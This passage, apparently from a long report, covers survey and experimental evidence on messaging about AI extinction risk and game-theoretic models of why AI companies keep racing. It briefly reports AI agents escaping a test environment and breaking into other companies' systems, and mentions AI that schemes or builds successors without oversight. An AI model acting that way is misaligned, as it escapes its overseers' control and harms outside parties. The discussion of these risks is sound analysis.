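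An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans aimed to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. Answers were weighted by age, education, past vote and other characteristics.

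Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it ranked last "across all demographics" is slightly overstated.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance should have had little effect on the scores:

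1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,540

The small number of messages is a bigger weakness. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, scored so poorly that it lowered the score for its whole theme. Three other sentences about extinction might have scored better or worse than the ones tested.

The result is a ranking, with no effect size in the usual sense. Under the standard scoring for such a test, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as most compelling and loses one each time someone picks it as least compelling, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero however compelling the messages are. The ranking could be the same if a message about jobs would persuade 40 percent of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction 38 percent, or if the figures were 2 percent and zero. The test had no comparison group that saw no message,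 and it didn't ask anyone to sign anything.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring behaviour. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, outlined message experiments in the United States and Britain. By March 2026 the organisation had results from a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

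This trial, too, is better evidence of how the messages rank than of how large their effects are, because an index score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. But extinction ranked last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so that result is fairly solid. The studies agree less about which message works best. Jobs ranked first in the American study but did only moderately well in the British trial, and the American study had no environmental messages.

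### Three proposed barriers

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. The message test did not examine any of them.

According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and colleagues set out in 1986, people who are reminded of death push the thought away and defend the beliefs they already hold. A message that everyone will die should have this effect on most people who hear it.

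People also underestimate exponential growth. If some ability of AI systems doubles every six months, it will grow about 1,000-fold in five years (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Someone who expects every six months to add only as much as the first will expect 11-fold growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself will sound like fiction to them.

The remaining barrier is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people have no personal reference point for it, whereas most can imagine losing a job or fearing for a child. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves.

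The authors acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. Their results give some reason to doubt that people avoid thoughts of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also threaten the listener's life, did better than messages about existential risk, and people in the focus groups kept returning to the suicides of two teenagers who had used AI chatbots. The lack of a personal reference point fits the ranking better, but not perfectly, because messages about inequality and mental health did poorly even though they concern everyday life.

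*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, presents another difficulty. The authors list it among the films that made the public care more about an issue, and say it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, people can face the prospect of mass death when they have images of it, and campaigners might do better to supply those images than to drop the subject.

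A lack of concern does not explain the ranking either. The paper reports that around 60 percent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey, 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. These levels of concern appear similar, so something else must make jobs a better campaign theme. The polls on losing control are also a reason to doubt that concern about it has fallen to 36 percent.

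That survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. For each of fifteen pairs of opposing statements, respondents marked where they stood between the two, and an algorithm sorted them into twenty groups. The authors recommend that campaigners start with two of these groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people, are educated, use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million, tend to be older and better off, and they worry more about society than about their own work.

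Both groups vote, protest or sign petitions more than most people do, which is one reason the researchers chose them, so their activism is not evidence that a particular message works. The messages were tested separately, in one country, and that test does not show that either group would respond best to messages about jobs or children.

### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other concerns

Some critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's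 benefits, or to a control group that read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, repeated the main questions from the earlier two. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
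|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. Only one result, a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms, suggested that the headlines distracted people from those harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger experiment. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

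This is good evidence that learning about extinction risk does not stop readers caring about bias or misinformation, at least in the short term. It cannot show how governments, funders or newspapers divide their attention, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. Ministers' time and research budgets are limited, but readers' concern may not be. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist and explicitly plays down current harms.

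The experiments are compatible with the message rankings, because a warning can raise concern and still be a poor way to get people to act. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article analyses beliefs rather than responses to the petition.

### Older explanations for inaction

Long before anyone polled the public about AI, psychologists found that concern often fails to grow in step with the number of lives at stake. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it killed 290,000. People wanted the same money to save about eleven times as many lives simply because more people were dying. Someone who thinks this way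 may find eight billion deaths little more alarming than a few thousand.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes the closest test on AI, a study led by Tabi Ward. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some stories followed one victim, and others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories about one victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only one set in the future, so a danger that has not yet happened can be made vivid. However, the study measured concern rather than action and did not cover extinction.

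Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tried to make people more sensitive to scale. They asked about extinction from any cause and named AI as one example. In one experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction this century would have to be to deserve society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent. It was 9.5 percent among participants who had first answered the same question about the death of a city of one million, evidently because the comparison made them see how much was at stake.

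But when participants then divided society's limited resources between preventing extinction and everyday problems such as healthcare and homelessness, the two groups gave almost the same answers. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh a risk's probability against its consequences also made no difference to priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data leave room for doubt. On a scale from −3 (everyday problems) to +3 (extinction), people who received no intervention averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. Something about the questionnaires or the samples changed the answers far more than either intervention did.

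Their surveys also show that agreement with a statement can be a poor guide to people's priorities. In one, 63 percent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent but thought it would have to reach 30 percent to become the top priority.

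A different theory holds that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when one worry grows, others shrink. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The pandemic provided a natural test. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents about climate change in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought it was did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Other studies found that climate worry fell during the pandemic, and the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence as mixed.

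Attention followed a different pattern from worry. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half once the pandemic began. People can stay just as worried about a danger while talking about it much less, and politicians are more likely to notice the talk than the worry. Nobody appears to have tested whether worries about other problems, such as prices or war, reduce concern about extinction from AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results are narrow evidence against the theory, since worry about extinction did not displace worry about AI's other harms.

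People may also fail to see what sets extinction apart from other disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the comparison, thought the latter was greater because only extinction destroys humanity's whole future. Few participants agreed with him in the original scenario, but more did when the researchers changed it.

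| Scenario | UK adults who agreed with Parfit | US adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| A reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors go on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

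Schubert and colleagues conclude that when people think about human extinction, they focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the long-term future unless someone mentions it. The researchers did not name AI as the cause of extinction in their experiment, and nobody seems to have repeated it with AI.

Their finding explains less about inaction than it may seem to. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills 1.6 billion more, so anyone who counts only deaths should see a greater difference between no catastrophe and the first one than between the first one and extinction. That person still has strong reason to prevent both, so a voter who never thinks about future generations could still demand much more action than governments now take.

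### Three hundred marchers and seven in ten Americans

In February 2026, the campaign group PauseAI held its largest protest so far, a London march against the dangers of advanced AI that drew about 300 people, according to the organisers. Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI, has drawn far more people. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published by the polling company Gallup in May, reported that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, 48 percent strongly. More than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against such projects. In one small Pennsylvania town, over 1,800 people signed a petition against a planned data centre, and the project did not go ahead.

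These figures measure actions that take different amounts of time, from seconds for a poll answer to a minute or two for a signature and up to a whole day for a march. In polls, about as many Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival as say they oppose a local data centre. The gap appears only in what people do about each issue, and it is too large to be explained entirely by the effort of attending a march.

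*From Catastrophic to Concrete* would predict this, because a data centre is a concrete nuisance. Residents object to its noise and its demands on water and electricity. Few are protesting against AI as such, and many might be content to see the data centre built somewhere else.

But a local project is also easier to oppose than extinction risk. The site and developer are known, the council will vote on a set date, and a few hundred angry residents may be enough to decide the outcome. People who fear extinction have no comparable vote to influence. The companies may be on another continent, one country's restraint may achieve little if others carry on, and everybody benefits from a safer world whether or not they marched for it.

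Coleman and colleagues asked people how far different actors could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0, the lowest of any group. In a separate survey, 92 percent thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. So most people do not see extinction as inevitable, but they doubt they can do much about it themselves.

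Job losses are a useful test of whether a threat's closeness is enough to cause unrest, because they are concrete and personal but have no obvious local target. If closeness were enough, job losses should cause as much unrest as data centres do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work, but they observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

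A study of petitions on other subjects had a similar result. Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* that outrage helped petitions spread but did not bring them more signatures. Petitions whose wording expressed agency, the sense that people can bring about change, did get more. This is only a correlation, and it is hard to reconcile with Social Change Lab's trial, in which anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Earlier campaigns over AI also succeeded where there was a local body to persuade. A member of Social Change Lab notes in the activism publication Waging Nonviolence (2025) that campaigners got San Francisco and other cities to ban facial recognition, but that such local campaigns have not yet combined into a movement about AI's larger risks.

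No experiment has shown whether extinction warnings prompt little action because the danger seems remote or because people lack a clear target. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the danger and the request independently. Participants would read about either extinction or job losses, then be asked either to sign a general petition or to write to a named legislator before a scheduled vote. If the lack of a target is the problem, the extinction warning should prompt much more action when people can write to the legislator than when they are offered the petition. If remoteness is the problem, it should prompt little action in either case.

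The march and both message studies also took place before September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies publicly called for slower development. People may respond differently to extinction warnings now that they come from the people building the technology.

### The case for stating the danger plainly

The most practical reply from those who think campaigners should talk openly about extinction is that campaigns tend to get what they ask for. A government could respond to fears about jobs with retraining schemes and to fears about children with age limits on chatbots, and neither would stop a company from building a system it cannot control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concedes that its strategy could get no further than such measures. It expresses hope for independent audits, safety tests before release and rules on liability, which would be useful against both everyday harms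 and catastrophes. Even those measures would not satisfy someone who thinks the most advanced systems should not be built at all.

Campaigners who fear extinction but talk only about jobs are hiding their main reason for campaigning, and they could lose the public's trust if this came out. Their silence may also discourage people who already worry about extinction from saying so.

Extinction risk from AI is a fit subject for public debate even though estimates of the odds differ widely. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, takes its title from the basic risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

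Plain speakers can also object that comparing single sentences is a poor test of an argument that takes an hour to explain. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Kestin and Soares found that the share of the audience who strongly agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate of the risk rose from 17 to 28 percent. Terror management theory would predict the opposite if talk of death made people turn away. However, the audience was self-selected, and the survey did not measure whether anyone acted afterward.

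Better evidence comes from politics. With a team of three, ControlAI, a campaign group that speaks openly about catastrophic risk, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures in public. Unlike most voters, legislators have staff, time for a proper briefing and the power to act on what they hear, so a warning that has little effect on a survey respondent may work well on a member of parliament. But politicians risk little by giving public backing, and voting for a law that a powerful industry opposes is a much bigger step. Before taking it, many legislators would want to know that their constituents cared, and on present evidence a campaign about extinction alone has not yet shown them that.

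## Why researchers and companies that see the risk keep building AI

The people who run the leading AI companies have far more say over how AI develops than most voters do. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as nuclear war. Their companies then went on to build far more powerful systems. Companies most often cite competition as the reason. Whether competition justifies racing depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing to a rival.

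### The 2023 statement and what followed

The CAIS statement was a one-sentence call to make reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority, and pollsters later put it to the public. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed it by the day of publication. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Executives from Microsoft and AI professors from Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

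Signing did not commit anyone to act. In March 2023, signatories of another open letter had asked for a specific action, a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but Time noted that the leaders of the AI companies had not signed it. Companies instead spent hundreds of billions of dollars on more advanced models, according to Slashdot's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

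In its filing for that sale, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This counts a little against some people's theory that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, since a share offering would be a good place to do that. But companies list even remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic's founders think a catastrophe is.

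### A race in which everyone cuts corners

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking for tools to slow AI development. It says "intense competitive pressure" is why no company or country slows down alone (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By 28 July, it had 1,134 signatures, including Amodei's. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

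*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates both OpenAI and Anthropic, presents a well-known model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

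A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how able any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its precautions by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because its own safe AI replaces a rival's. But with n equally cautious teams, it would have won 1 time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

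s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If there are two teams and both µ and e equal 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own ability, or every team's. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
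|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these examples, the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It is lowest when no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. But teams that know everyone's ability are no more dangerous here than teams that know only their own, and they are less dangerous when e is 0.5. AI companies publish test scores for each new model, so their situation is closer to the right-hand column than to the left.

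The model's most important limitation here is that, at maximum enmity, it treats a disaster as exactly as bad as a rival's success. That may be fair for a failed product, but most people would consider human extinction much worse than coming second.

### When losing the race is better than winning it

A simple example shows how much this changes. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of the prize, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. If only one races, it has a 90 percent chance and its rival 10 percent, and the risk is 10 percent. If both race, their chances are equal again and the risk is 15 percent. Nobody gets the prize if there is a catastrophe, and both companies bear its cost. A company that races alone when a catastrophe costs 100 can therefore expect:

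0.90 × 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 100 = 71

| Cost of catastrophe | Company's choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Careful | 42.5 | −1 |
| 100 | Race | 71 | 27.5 |
| 1,000 | Careful | −2.5 | −91 |
| 1,000 | Race | −19 | −107.5 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 27.5 each, although they would have got 42.5 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If the loss is 1,000, each company does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so they don't need an agreement.

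Racing stops being the better choice when the loss from a catastrophe reaches 670, because racing adds 33.5 to a company's expected prize and 5 percentage points to the risk, and 33.5 ÷ 0.05 = 670. Only a much larger loss would deter a company that thinks the risk is smaller. If the three risks were 1, 2 and 3 percent, the loss would have to reach 3,870.

Whether racing makes sense also depends on whose losses the company counts. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so in financial terms the loss from extinction is not much greater than the potential gain. An executive who counts her own life and her children's should consider the loss far greater, and a government that counts its whole population should consider it greater still. Competition is therefore a good explanation for why a company races if it thinks only about money or its leaders consider the risk small, but a poor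 explanation for why people race if they believe that doing so adds five percentage points to the chance that everyone dies.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, made a similar point before the 2023 statement. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a game in which two players each decide whether to build AI. A player who builds gives up 1 point. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 points. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 points from the other. When the chance of disaster is 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other. If the other holds back, building brings an expected loss of 1 point and holding back brings no loss. If the other builds, building brings an expected loss of 6 points and holding back a loss of 10. With these payoffs, a player should build whatever the other does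 if the risk is below 45 percent, and should never build if it is above 90 percent.

Grace made up the payoffs, and she points out that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. Her game shows that rivals who seem to be in an arms race may need only an assurance that the other side will hold back to do the same. She later added, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023), that the AI itself might win a race to build AI.

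### The case that states would choose a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium say that a state that stops developing AI will lose to one that continues. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models this choice for two states that want superintelligent AI. Each can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe, which makes it more likely to lose. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about what it takes to win, and how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe victory.

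According to the paper's formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation) both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to do what the other does, as in Grace's game. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. When one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind takes the risk of racing to catch up.

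The 15 percent figure is a rough choice, since AI researchers' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment is 5 percent. With a 5 percent risk, the two limits become 2.9 and 5.2, so a government that considered extinction ten times worse than losing supremacy would still pause in either case.

If so, it is odd that no government has paused. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are starting to see the danger as greater, citing expert statements, opinion polls and official action since 2023. This is the weakest part of their case, because YouGov's polls found American concern about extinction about the same in spring 2026 as three years earlier, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's order on AI safety. The model also treats each state as one person with stable aims. Roussel and colleagues concede that a president who faces an election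 every four years may act against the country's long-term interest, and that rivals might not be able to verify a pause. Still, their result shifts the question from whether restraint can ever be rational to whether leaders believe the danger is real and trust each other to stop.

### Is competition the real reason?

If competition is what stops companies from slowing down, they should welcome rules that bind everyone. Some of their behaviour is consistent with this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and that Altman told White House officials that AI development needed pacing. For years, though, the industry asked for much less. Amodei has written that Anthropic and other safety advocates concentrated on transparency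 laws, export controls on chips and data about jobs, which were "not enough" but seemed to be all that was possible.

Companies have some room to slow down without an agreement, even when they face competition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI paused alone and remained one of the leading companies. However, a short stop after an embarrassing failure sets a company back much less than a year's delay would.

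Most researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey did not prefer slower progress even if every project slowed equally, and competition cannot explain that either.

### Better a careful developer than a careless one

Anthropic gives a more positive reason for taking part. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it expected AI to have an enormous impact but was not confident that the outcome would be good. In a later text, quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, the company calls its position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than developers who care less.

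The best evidence that building leading models helps a company warn about their risks came in April 2026. Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A critic without a leading model could not have given that warning. Axios credits the disclosure with pushing the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.

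But an extra competitor also speeds up the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with maximum enmity, µ = 1 and no information about ability, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. The newcomer would have to be much more careful than the others to offset the added risk, and a team that careful would usually lose. Any benefit from its joining would have to come from something the model leaves out, such as safety research that rivals adopt or influence over governments.

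It is also hard for a company to stay careful when it needs to keep up with its rivals. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a post that accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI, then releasing models that it described as doing so. Anthropic's 2026 share filing is clearer evidence, since impressions are difficult to check. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself, and that it will not slow down alone. In June the company had warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

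Bengio points out that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. He thinks none of them is ready to build advanced AI safely. If he is right, it matters little which one builds it first. Grace also doubts that the good intentions of whoever switches on a dangerous system would make much difference, although she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

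In one of Grace's models, a careful developer can do more good by giving up the lead. She assumes that a rival spends nothing on safety, that safety work helps the rival half as much as it helps the developer who does it, and that unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The developer should then put everything into safety, even though this reduces its chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero, because its research would take the rival's AI from unsafe to half as safe as it could be. This works only if the rival uses the research and if people can do useful safety research without building the most advanced models themselves, and Anthropic's bet assumes that they can't.

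### Benefits that seem worth the risk

Some researchers may keep building AI because they think its benefits are worth the danger. Most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 were optimistic on balance, and in Charles Jones's models, the hope of a much longer life can make even a high risk acceptable. Grace describes this hope in personal terms, since a delay would make little difference to future generations but could mean that people alive now die just before AI makes much longer lives possible.

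This argument compares building AI now with never building it, but the choice is usually between building it now and building it later, perhaps more safely. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Even if AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. To favor delay on these terms, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent would need to believe that an extra year of safety work could remove about a seventh of it. That isn't obviously true, but it is much easier to defend than giving up AI altogether.

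Grace adds that narrower, less dangerous systems might provide many of the medical benefits. Consent is also an issue, because a researcher who is willing to risk her own life would be risking everyone else's too.

### Pay, status and love of the work

People find it hard to believe that their own work is dangerous. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter published on 8 October 2026, Bengio admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He could no longer believe this after ChatGPT was released in 2022. Bengio was a university professor, so his account suggests that attachment to the work can lead researchers to dismiss the risk even without an AI company's salary.

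Grace noticed similar motives among people who feared AI but would not consider slowing it down. They found it fascinating to work out how minds function. Opposing other people's work felt hostile to them, especially when those people were friends. They also loved technology and disliked sounding like its enemies.

If jobs strongly shaped beliefs, industry researchers should be much less worried than academics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that industry researchers agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (an average of 3.57 versus 3.27 on a five-point scale). But fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry, so the difference may be due to chance. The industry respondents were also less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time. AI Impacts' much larger survey found the same median estimate of extinction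 risk in both groups.

Pay and status explain why people stay in a job more convincingly than they explain why people would deny the danger. Of the 1,134 people on the July copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 gave their names, so many employees evidently feel able to state their concern publicly and go on working. The most senior signatories may have made this easier, since employees take little risk when they sign alongside their chief executive, although Fortune (2026) called the list a striking statement from an industry under enormous commercial pressure.

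Companies are under strong financial pressure to keep building AI. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. A company with those commitments needs its income to keep growing, and a long pause would threaten that. A slowdown could also hurt the savings of people outside the industry, since Axios reports that about 40 percent of the stock market's value is tied to expectations about AI.

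### "It will happen anyway"

Many employees doubt that they can change the outcome. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and resigned from Anthropic in September, as describing an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his former colleagues. They had accepted that the race would go on, so they tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

Much of this is realistic. If one engineer leaves, the company will probably hire another, who may care less about safety. Still, even a small effect can matter when the stakes are this large. If someone's departure lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average. But nobody knows how large the effect is, or even whether leaving helps or harms.

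Grace also questions the assumption that people always build a technology once it becomes possible. Almost no one tries to clone humans, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Many of these restraints arose without a treaty, because people in different countries reached similar views about what was acceptable. AI will be harder to restrain. None of these technologies had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, and a government that fears falling behind its rivals has a stronger reason to want AI than cloned humans.

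In 2022 Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies that the danger was huge would probably produce a decent slowdown. Within six months three of the most important had signed the extinction statement, but no slowdown has followed so far. Either they were less convinced than the statement suggests, or leaders' conviction isn't enough to slow development.

Bengio thinks the fatalists should leave their companies. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all employees' access to information and resources. But he argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. In September he had told the UN Security Council that companies admit to catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security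 Council*). He writes that Altman and Amodei gave the council speeches much like his. Altman told it, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio thinks the chief executives do not act as if they believe they have a choice.

Bengio also offers people at AI companies another place to work. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, is trying to build AI that follows people's safety instructions and does not scheme against them. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio therefore has an interest in recruiting people from the companies, as almost anyone making such an offer would. Critics cited in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* object that leading AI systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that his approach may arrive too late to matter.

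The effect of leaving probably depends on how many people do it. If a few of the most worried employees go, the companies will lose some of their internal critics and carry on at nearly the same speed. If several hundred experienced researchers left together, even a rich company would need a long time to replace them. Employees are in a similar position to the players in Grace's game, where the best choice depends on what others do. If a pledge to resign took effect only once 500 colleagues had signed it, no one would have to leave alone. It would also show how many of those who say they have accepted the race as inevitable would act if they thought it could make a difference.

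## The United States in autumn 2026: warnings, an election and three bills

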